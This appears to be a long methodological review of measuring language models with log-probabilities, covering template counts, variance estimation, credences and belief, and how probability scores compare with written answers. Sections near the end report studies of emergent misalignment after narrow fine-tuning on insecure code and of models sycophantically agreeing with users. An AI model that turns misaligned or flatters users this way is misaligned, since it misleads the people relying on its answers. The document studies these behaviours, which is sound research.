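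The researcher has to look at the templates one by one, and enough of them to include a bad one. If a share $q$ of acceptable templates is bad and the researcher draws templates at random, the number needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad template is

$$n_t \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1 - q)}$$

For the 15% in the example, that is 19 templates. It takes 59 to include one of the worst 5%, and 299 to include one of the worst 1%. Searching by altering bad templates may find one of these faster, but it doesn't show how common they are.

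Identifying the most extreme template is harder still, because the scores also depend on the items. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranked the same prompts by accuracy under different random conditions. Even with 200 examples, the prompt that most often ranked first did so in at most about 60% of the conditions. The worst prompt is probably just as hard to identify. A researcher who finds an alarming template should therefore score it again on new items, because part of its extreme score is probably luck.

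The most extreme score grows with the number of templates, as does the gap between the best and worst formats. If the effects are normally distributed, the worst of ten templates in the example averages 1.5 nats above the model's mean, and the worst of a hundred averages 2.4.

Messing applies the same arithmetic to developers who try several configurations and publish the best result. In a simulation based on judges' ratings of political answers, choosing the best of ten configurations raised the reported score by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over eight wordings instead of one reduced that increase by only 12%, while using three judges reduced it by 30%.

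### Estimating the number by resampling

The formulas so far need estimates of several variance components. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a method that needs only a batch of scores from one reference model:

1. Choose a tolerance and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. They suggest 0.01, or one accuracy point, and 10%.
2. Define the set of acceptable prompts. For multiple-choice tests, they varied the wording of the instruction, the order of the answers, the answer labels and the separators between answers.
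3. Run the reference model with a large number of random prompts (they used 100) and treat the average as the truth. Then draw many smaller sets of prompts from the 100 and record how far each set's average is from the truth. The required number is the smallest set size for which the 95th percentile of these errors is within the tolerance.
4. Score every model with that many random prompts, and report the whole distribution.

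The procedure is slightly stricter than its stated risk of 10% implies, because only 5% of the errors lie above the 95th percentile. But it also applies the tolerance of 0.01 to the variance between prompts, where it is far too loose. The largest such variance in the study was 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would pass.

Lior and colleagues tried the method on five models current in early 2025, scoring written answers for accuracy. They conclude that the required number of prompts depends on both the test and the model, and their published variances show how widely it can differ. The table converts these variances into standard deviations and estimates the number of prompts needed for a tolerance of one percentage point, using $n = (1.96 \times SD / 0.01)^2$, where SD is a proportion.

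| Model | Standard deviation on GPQA-Diamond (points) | Prompts needed | Standard deviation on MMLU (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 35 | under 0.7 | 1 or 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2 | 39 | 1.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.1 | 196 | 5.6 | 120 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.0 | 16 | under 0.7 | 1 or 2 |
| Grok-3 | 1.7 | 12 | 1.0 | 4 |

A reference model can therefore suggest the wrong number of prompts for another model. Lior and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as their reference, and found that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B would have given a safe upper limit on the number of prompts Llama-3.3-70B needed. But the 39 prompts that are enough for Llama-3.3-70B on GPQA-Diamond would leave DeepSeek-V3's average uncertain by about 2.2 points instead of one. A researcher who uses a reference model should check the spread again for each model in the final study.

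The method also treats the questions as fixed. GPQA-Diamond has 198 of them, and with an accuracy near 40%, the choice of questions alone adds a margin of error of about 7 points. Estimating the average over prompts to within one point therefore gives a precise score only for those 198 questions, not for scientific knowledge in general. On SimpleQA, the researchers drew a new set of 1,000 questions for each prompt. For four of the five models, most of the variance they report is no larger than changing the questions would produce by itself, so it is little evidence of how much prompts matter.

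The method also works for measures other than accuracy. For log-probability margins, the researcher would set the tolerance in nats. With the invented components and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the researcher would need 15 templates, the same number as for one model's level on a fixed set of items.

### Covering many templates on a small budget

A researcher who wants the distribution of scores over 100 templates doesn't have to score every item in every template. Maia Polo and colleagues developed a method called PromptEval that scores a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest. It uses a model from educational testing:

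$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_t - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is how favorable template $t$ is and $\beta_i$ is how difficult item $i$ is. The software picks template-item pairs to test so that every template gets about the same number of items and every item appears in about the same number of templates. It then estimates $\theta_t$ and $\beta_i$, predicts the missing answers and computes each template's accuracy from the observed and predicted answers. In more elaborate versions, $\theta_t$ depends on features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text, so that the estimate for one template also uses results from similar templates.

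Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks for which they had complete results, with between 100 and 259 templates per task. The smallest sample was 200 scored answers per task, about 1% of the template-question combinations. On a task with 100 questions, that is as many answers as running two templates in full. Averaging each template's own answers works badly with a sample this small, since most templates have only one or two. Every version of PromptEval had smaller errors than this average. Two hundred answers were enough to estimate the median template's accuracy well, but the 5th and 95th percentiles usually needed more. Overall, the researchers estimated that accurate results take as many answers as two to four single-template evaluations.

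In another experiment, GPT-4o mini graded four chat models of similar ability using 100 different judge prompts. PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores across these prompts from 2% of the possible gradings. In the complete data, the ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the prompts.

PromptEval assumes that a favorable template helps equally on every item. Earlier studies found that template effects vary considerably from item to item, and this variation acts as extra noise. The tests used right-or-wrong answers and judges' grades, not log-probability margins, so PromptEval's accuracy for margins is unknown. An ordinary regression with one effect per template and one per item would be the natural counterpart for margins.

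A researcher who only needs an average can more simply give each item a different template. *Instance-level Randomization* (2025) randomizes the template and all other such conditions separately for each item, repeats the test and averages the results. The study reports that this is about as robust as earlier methods and takes less than half the computation.

The invented components show why this works. These are the standard errors for one model's average margin:

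| Design | Measurements | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, all in one template | 100 | 1.00 |
| 100 items, spread over 10 templates | 100 | 0.43 |
| 100 items, each in all 10 templates | 1,000 | 0.39 |
| 100 items, each in its own template | 100 | 0.32 |

Spreading the items over ten templates takes no more compute than using one and removes more than half of the error. Scoring every item in all ten templates (a crossed design) takes ten times as much compute and reduces the error only a little further. But when each item is scored in only one template, the researcher can't easily tell whether a high margin comes from the item or from its template, so a study of either still needs a crossed design.

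### Where extra conditions stop helping

In most studies, adding prompt variations improves precision quickly at first and then hardly at all. Messing projected the standard error for 360 possible designs of AILuminate, a safety test in which judges classified 141 answers as safe or unsafe. The projections started from a design with one judge and one wording of the grading instruction.

| Design, always with 141 answers | Cost | Standard error |
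|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 judge | 1× | baseline |
| 3 wordings, 3 judges | 9× | 49% lower |
| 5 wordings, 3 judges, 8 repeats | 120× | a further 3% lower |

The largest design uses 13 times as many calls as the middle one but is barely more precise, because it has the same answers and judges. Most of the extra calls are repeats, which add almost no precision. Beyond about 1,000 calls, no design on the list became much more precise.

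The 49% combines the effects of more wordings and more judges. A log-probability study doesn't need judges or repeats, so its whole budget can go to templates and items. The same flattening will occur once most of the remaining error comes from whichever of the two the researcher hasn't increased.

### The size of a pilot

Researchers can find out which source of variance matters most from a small pilot study. Messing suggests these minimum sizes for judged or sampled answers:

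| Purpose | Items | Wordings | Repeats | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest source of variance | 30 | 2 | 3 | 180 |
| Get usable estimates of the components | 30 | 3 | 5 | 450 |

For confidence intervals that are close to correct, at least two judges should also grade some of the items.

Messing compared a somewhat larger pilot of 4,050 calls with a full study of political answers that used 54,000. The pilot had 30 items, three wordings, three judges, three temperature settings and five repeats. It correctly identified the main sources of variance. It predicted the full study's error variance to within 5.8% when judges compared answers in pairs, but its prediction was 25.5% too low when they rated answers from 1 to 5. The pilot was a subset of the full study's data, so a pilot using a new sample might predict less accurately.

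Three wordings are too few for log-probability work if the template is the main concern. In Messing's simulations, the estimated prompt variance is within 4% of the true value on average with three or more wordings, but a single pilot can still be off by a large factor in either direction. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. A log-probability researcher can use that many by dropping the repeats, since 450 measurements cover 30 items in 15 templates.

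If the claim compares models, the pilot needs several models. With five models and ten templates, a model×template variance estimated at 0.6 has an interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.0. In the example of two models 1 nat apart, this means the study could need anywhere from four to ten templates. The models in the pilot should also resemble those in the main study. In Messing's simulations, when one model's variance components were used to plan a study of a much noisier or steadier model, the predicted error was wrong by more than half, but the advice on what to increase was still right about nine times out of ten.

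### A procedure

1. Write down the claim and the rules for an acceptable template before scoring anything. Kishore advises fixing the marking criteria, varying only features that shouldn't matter, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. Automatic paraphrases need this check. In *State of What Art?* (2024), people accepted 90% of the paraphrased instructions for one benchmark and 84% for another. At those rates, an unchecked set of ten would contain at least one faulty template about 65% to 80% of the time.

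2. Run a crossed pilot, with every model, item and template in combination. About ten templates and 30 items are a reasonable start for log-probabilities. Record the option mass for each template, and remove a template only for a fault that the rules already cover, not because its scores look odd.

3. Estimate the variance components and their intervals with a mixed model. Keep the scores on the scale of the final claim.

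4. Put the components into the formula for the claim. If the budget allows, use the upper end of the interval for the template component, since the pilot may have underestimated it. Compare the cost of more templates with that of more items, and consider spreading items over templates if only the average matters. If even a generous number of templates can't reach the target, narrow the claim.

5. Report the average with a standard error that includes the templates, and next to it the standard deviation between templates and the number of templates. Lior and colleagues recommend a box plot. For a safety claim, add the share of templates in which the harmful answer wins and the wording of the worst one, and publish the score for every template so that other researchers can test a different claim with the same data.

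## Whether a stable score reflects beliefs or predicts behavior

A researcher can make a log-probability score steady by using enough templates. Researchers test whether the steady score reflects a belief or predicts what the model will write (its validity) by comparing it with other measurements, such as the model's other answers. Reliability matters in these comparisons too, because noise in either measurement makes the link between them look weaker than it is.

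### How noise hides a real connection

Suppose a researcher measures a misalignment margin in many models and wants to know whether it predicts how often they write misaligned answers. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \, \rho_y}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation without any error, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. With a reliability of 0.5 for the margin and 0.8 for the judged rate, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.9 × √0.4, or 0.57. Statisticians call this attenuation. Even a perfect connection would appear as only 0.63. If more templates raised the margin's reliability to 0.9, the same true correlation would appear as 0.76.

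A researcher who knows both reliabilities can reverse the calculation by dividing 0.57 by the square root of their product, √0.4, to recover 0.9. This works only with the right kind of reliability. Cronbach's alpha might be 0.97 for the same margin because it counts template effects as real differences between models. The corrected correlation would then be 0.65, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that margins and behavior are only weakly related.

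The formula also fails if the two measurements share errors. If both use the same multiple-choice layout, a model's bias toward the letter A affects both, and they can correlate even if neither measures misalignment. Correlations calculated from only a few models are also imprecise. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.88.

Perfect reliability would remove the noise and leave the true correlation, which could be zero. If every misaligned reply in a test had 60 tokens, every aligned reply had 20, and the score were the sum of the log-probabilities, the shorter, aligned reply would score higher almost every time, in almost any template. The models' rankings might be very steady too, but they would mostly reflect how well each model predicts long texts.

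### "Yes" against "no" as a degree of belief

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence, and express it as a number from 0 to 1. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to claims about the world, so anyone who wants to speak of its credences needs a rule for getting from one to the other. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose one. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim, add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and do the same for all the ways of disagreeing. The credence is

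$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total for agreement and $ds(p)$ the total for disagreement. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.50, other forms of agreement such as "yeah" and "indeed" have 0.10, all forms of "no" have 0.15, and the remaining 0.25 belongs to evasions such as "As an AI, I can't comment on that." The credence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. In practice, a researcher may count only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.77 here.

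This is the renormalized score from earlier, used here as a measure of credence, and it still ignores low option mass. If the model evaded the question 99% of the time, its credence could still be 0.80. That is defensible for a theory of belief, since a person who declines to answer may still have an opinion, but it makes the credence a poor guide to what the model will say.

Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p" when determining a model's credence. They want to ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence, which would be circular if those expressions helped determine the credence.

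They also don't require the credences in p and in "not p" to add up to 1. Rational believers should meet that standard, but a model can fail it and still have credences. The philosopher James Joyce justified the standard in 1998 by proving that credences which break the rules of probability can always be replaced by ones that are closer to the truth whatever the facts. For example, a model might have a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in "not p". If the penalty for each credence is its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, the total penalty is 0.45 if p is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would have lower penalties in both cases, 0.405 and 0.605.

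Asking about both p and "not p" is also an easy check on the measurement. A model with a general tendency to say "yes" gives high credences to both. If the tendency adds the same amount to both log-odds, a researcher can remove it by subtracting the log-odds of "not p" from those of p and halving the result. For credences of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in "not p", the log-odds are 0.847 and 0.405. Half the difference is 0.221, which corresponds to a credence of 0.555 in p, compared with the 0.7 a study would have reported if it had asked only about p.

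### Whether a text predictor can believe anything

A rule for calculating a model's credences doesn't show that the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but they question what kind of representation these are. Beliefs have to meet a standard of truth, while other representations can be false without being faulty. For example, someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it.

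Pretraining sets a different standard for a base model, which is how well it matches the probabilities of its training text. An internal state is faulty if it makes those predictions worse. A model might even form a false but simpler picture of the world that predicts its training text better, and by this standard nothing would be wrong with that picture. They conclude that base models do not in general have beliefs, even if these models contain a lot of accurate information.

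They reply that fine-tuning can add the missing standard. When people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness and training adjusts the model to get higher ratings, its internal states acquire the function of being true as well as that of predicting text. Training on text that someone deliberately selected for its truth could do the same, though text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. Connecting the model to a camera could also work.

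Raters reward what they believe to be true, which isn't always true. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection but don't resolve it, noting that human perception poses a similar problem. They therefore conclude only that such models "might well have beliefs".

The argument is another reason for log-probability studies to describe results from base models and assistants differently. It also makes inconsistency harder to interpret. If an assistant assigns more than 50% probability to both a claim and its negation, it may be reasoning badly, or it may accurately reflect training text in which people contradict one another.

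The proposal has two further limits. First, it covers only what its authors call revealed belief, meaning belief as it shows in answers to questions, and they say it won't work for a model that can lie. This excludes the case that most worries alignment researchers. Second, it names one question, "Is it the case that p?", but many others would work equally well, and each would give a somewhat different credence. The definition gives no way to choose between them.

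### One belief behind sixteen answers

An older approach treats agreement between answers as the evidence for belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) checked whether models gave the same answer to paraphrases and accepted the consequences of their answers. For example, a model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "A viper has a brain". The models, which had only about 100 million parameters, were consistent across paraphrases less than 70% of the time, so the researchers credited them with belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

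Smolin and Wilder (September 2026) turn the idea into a prediction test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If a model has a degree of belief about something, that one number should explain its answers to many different questions. Each answer is then a noisy measurement of the belief, much as each template gives a noisy measurement of a margin.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For every case, each model answered 16 differently framed prompts. One asked for a probability, two offered five ranges or levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different clothes. For example, these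 three should all lead to the same choice:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide on screening, given that missing a sick patient is twice as costly as screening a healthy one.

The statistical model behind the test has one hidden number $z$ per case, between 0 and 1. The chance that the model under study says yes to decision $j$ is

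$$\ln \frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{P(\text{no}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln \frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Each prompt has its own constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, which stay the same for every case. $\beta_j$ must be positive, so a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely. Without such a restriction, any pattern of answers could pass the test, because one real number can in principle encode any pattern.

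Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on some of the cases. On new cases, they estimated $z$ from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated $z$ from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions, as one would expect if a single belief lay behind the answers.

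They also used the constants from two domains to predict decisions in the third, and the constants from two ways of framing a decision to predict decisions under the third. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models. Weaker models showed framing effects, and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for an equivalent decision.

All of these answers were text sampled after the models had reasoned in writing. Smolin and Wilder did not measure any log-probabilities, so their results don't show that a "yes" against "no" credence would track the hidden number. Someone could test this by adding the credence to their 16 measurements and checking how well it predicts the others.

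The test is demanding, but all the questions about a case draw on the same facts. A program that added up a patient's risk factors would give consistent answers about screening and betting, and few people would say it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with every result and still deny that models have beliefs. They show that, in practice, one can predict these models' new answers well by treating their answers as signs of one underlying belief, at least when each answer is a single decision about something that is either true or false.

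### Sentence probabilities against questions about sentences

The best evidence for log-probabilities comes from linguistics, where researchers know the right answers. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what a model knows about English. One way to test whether it knows that "The keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb is to give it those words and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". The other is to quote the words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities after the question.

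They did this with six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3.5. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible ending (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the questions. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct probabilities.

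Hu and Levy suggest that this resembles linguists' distinction between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which is how well they use it on a given occasion. A model's sentence probabilities may follow a grammatical rule even when the model answers a question about that rule incorrectly, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the rule.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, extended the comparison to base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters. The hardest of their three sets of sentences swaps two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". These are the accuracies for Mistral:

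| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the log-probabilities of the two sentences | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Ask which of the two is more plausible, 1 or 2 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Ask for a rating of each from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Ask of each, "Is this sentence plausible?" | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

For the instruction-tuned Mistral, only one of the prompts identified the plausible sentence more often than log-probabilities did. The other two models, Falcon and MPT, did no better than guessing with any of the prompts, while their log-probabilities were higher for the plausible sentence 71 to 79% of the time on this set and over 90% of the time on the other two sets. Kauf and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities are the more dependable measure, although they fall short of human judgments.

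In the last row of the table, the model had to answer "yes" to the plausible sentence and "no" to the implausible one, so a model that always prefers "yes" would score zero. The base model's 0.14 is below the 0.25 expected from guessing, which suggests a strong preference for one of the two words. Such a preference could also distort credences measured this way.

In most of these comparisons, the method that did worse was also a log-probability measurement. For the questions about grammar, Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of "1" and "2", rather than having the models write answers. Their evidence therefore favors scoring whole sentences in pairs and counts somewhat against inferring a belief from the probability of "yes".

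### First tokens and written answers

The case against log-probabilities comes from comparing them with what models write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions, each in ten option orders. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. They identified the written choice with a trained classifier that was 99% accurate on test replies.

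On 414 questions from opinion surveys, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the model's written answer up to 66% of the time for the smallest Llama-2 chat model, and about 13% of the time for the largest. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, the two differed on 9 to 51% of questions, depending on the model. Refusals caused many of the mismatches. When a model writes "I can't take a position on this", one of A, B and C is still the most probable at the first token, so the software records an opinion that no user would see. The smallest Llama-2 model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios but still received a first-token score on all of them.

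Refusals explain only part of the disagreement. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama-2 model chose C about 85% of the time under the first-token method, but its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

The follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested which kind of answer is steadier. The last two columns show how much the answers to MMLU questions varied when the options were reordered, measured as entropy in bits. Zero means the answer never changed, and 1 means an even split between two answers.

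| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Variation, first token | Variation, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The choice of method made little difference for Mistral, which usually starts its reply with a letter. For the other three models, the written answers were more accurate and steadier than the log-probability scores. This was partly because the software read the wrong token, since Llama-2 starts its replies with a space and Gemma usually repeats the word "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead made the scores slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers.

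### Why both can be right

These findings are compatible because they concern different probabilities and different claims. The linguistic studies scored complete, natural sentences to test whether the model distinguishes good ones from bad ones, while the multiple-choice studies scored a single letter to test whether it matches the model's own reply. A model can assign sensible probabilities to sentences even if the first token of its chat replies depends mainly on its habit of phrasing them politely.

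Scoring full replies, as in the study of first-person reactions, falls between the two. It doesn't depend on a single token, but the replies are still not in the model's own words. Neither of the multiple-choice studies tested it, and Wang and colleagues call for such a comparison.

All of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and most of the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Later work suggests that the problems with option scoring continue. In 2025, *Flaw or Artifact?* found that results varied much less across templates when answers were judged than when the options were scored by log-likelihood. In 2026, Guo and colleagues found Qwen3-4B putting nearly all its probability on the letter A when the software was set to read a number.

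Hu and Levy's case rests partly on models being bad at reporting what they know, which may have changed. In Smolin and Wilder's test, asking the strongest models for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were clearly worse. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but we should not assume that direct probabilities still have the advantage over questions that they had in 2023.

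### Margins and misaligned answers

Researchers can test a prediction about a model's behavior by letting the model write. Two 2026 studies of emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that can follow narrow training, did this and reached different conclusions about the margin.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses the margin as its main measure for three reasons: the judge's grades are coarse, a margin is differentiable, and the judged rates did not separate training on insecure code from training on the same code presented as material for a security course. The two should differ, because the educational framing largely prevented the misalignment in earlier research. Here the judge found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after the insecure code and in 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version, so the difference was absent or even reversed.

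The margin did separate them. Nadaf, the study's author, calculated how the first step of each training run would shift the margin. The insecure code shifted it further towards misalignment than the educational version did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was consistent but small, about 7% of the shift they had in common.

The margin may be a more sensitive measure than the answers, or the two kinds of training may have produced equally well-behaved models, in which case the margin detected a difference that did not affect the answers. Other results in the study support some caution. A first step on harmless chat data pushed the margin further towards misalignment, relative to the size of the step, than a first step on insecure code did. Full training on the educational code also raised the margin on average. The first-step measurement predicted later changes in the margin well,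 with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but this does not show that the margin predicts behavior.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, from October 2026, cautions against reading its margin as a misalignment rate, and its data show why. Three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different kind of harmful advice, took the same nine prompts in both ways:

| Training data | Average margin (nats per token) | Written answers judged misaligned |
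|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Extreme sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

A margin compares two specific replies, while the misalignment rate adds up the probabilities of every misaligned reply the model could write. The margins here are practically zero, but that doesn't show that the models have no particular leaning or that they misbehave half the time. If all possible replies were equally probable, every margin would be zero, yet the model would misbehave 40% of the time if 40% of those replies were misaligned, and 1% of the time if 1% were.

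Changes in a margin can be more informative than its level. If training multiplied the probability of every misaligned reply by the same factor relative to every aligned one, the total margin of any pair and the log-odds of misbehaving would both rise by the logarithm of that factor. A rise of 3 nats would take a misalignment rate from 1% to about 17%. Real training doesn't affect all replies equally, so this prediction is accurate only to the extent that the chosen pair is typical.

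In the October study, the margin moved in the right direction for all three models but barely differed between them. It rose by 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 nats per token over the original model on ten other prompts. On a separate set of 168 prompts, the judged rates of misalignment were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. The financial model had the highest judged rate, but its margin rose only 0.006 nats per token more than the others'. The medical model wrote all the reply pairs, so they may not have been typical of what the other models would say.

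### Multiple choice and open answers in safety tests

A test can also misjudge a model's behavior by showing it a list of answers. In an experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, five models answered 220 matched questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the measured safety rate by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias, 5.7 on one of truthfulness and 19.6 on one of sycophancy. It lowered the score on MMLU by 9.2 points.

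The sycophancy results differed greatly between models. These are the shares of answers that did not simply agree with the user:

| Model | With options | Without options | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 14.3 |

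GPT-5.2 looks least sycophantic in one format, and Claude Opus 4.6 does in the other. DeepSeek and Mistral also swap ranks. One possible reason is that a list of options includes the flattering answer, which the model would otherwise have to come up with itself.

The scoring methods also differed. Software extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice replies, while a judge graded the open answers, so some of the gap may come from how lenient or strict the judge was. Equal leniency on every test wouldn't explain why the MMLU score fell, but each test had its own grading instructions, so the judge's leniency may have varied.

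Neither format used log-probabilities. If a study compares the probabilities of the option letters, listing the options would affect its scores, and the first-token mismatch could affect them too. Its results are therefore a doubtful guide to what the same model says in an open conversation.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the first token an even weaker guide to the answer. Kim and No (2026) measured this in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. On school math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually starts with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". Kim and No forced the model to start with either its most probable word or its twentieth most probable, then let it continue normally. The top word was about 50,000 times as probable as the twentieth, but the model solved 87.7% of the problems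 when it started with the top word and 85.4% when it started with the twentieth.

A researcher could instead measure the probability of the final answer. Measured straight after the question, it describes a model that answers without thinking, which may not be the model people use. Measured after some reasoning, it depends on what that reasoning happened to be. The probability that a user would see answer $a$ is an average over every line of reasoning $w$ the model might write:

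$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid c) \, P(a \mid c, w)$$

The sum has too many terms to add up, so the researcher has to sample some reasoning and average the results. Suppose five samples give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The average is 0.59, which is close to undecided, even though the model is almost certain of its answer in each sample. With this much spread, the researcher would need about 110 samples to get a standard error of 0.05. The researcher also has to average the probabilities rather than the log-odds, because averaging the log-odds of these five samples and converting back gives 0.67.

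Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's written reasoning affects the probability it gives, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five chains of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which reasoning the model had written. Answers to the same case also predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, though answers that followed different reasoning usually still had some predictive value.

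Log-probabilities from these models therefore now have sampling noise. Researchers can still take the measurement on open-weight models if they sample enough reasoning, but they can't on OpenAI's current models because the company restricts log-probabilities.
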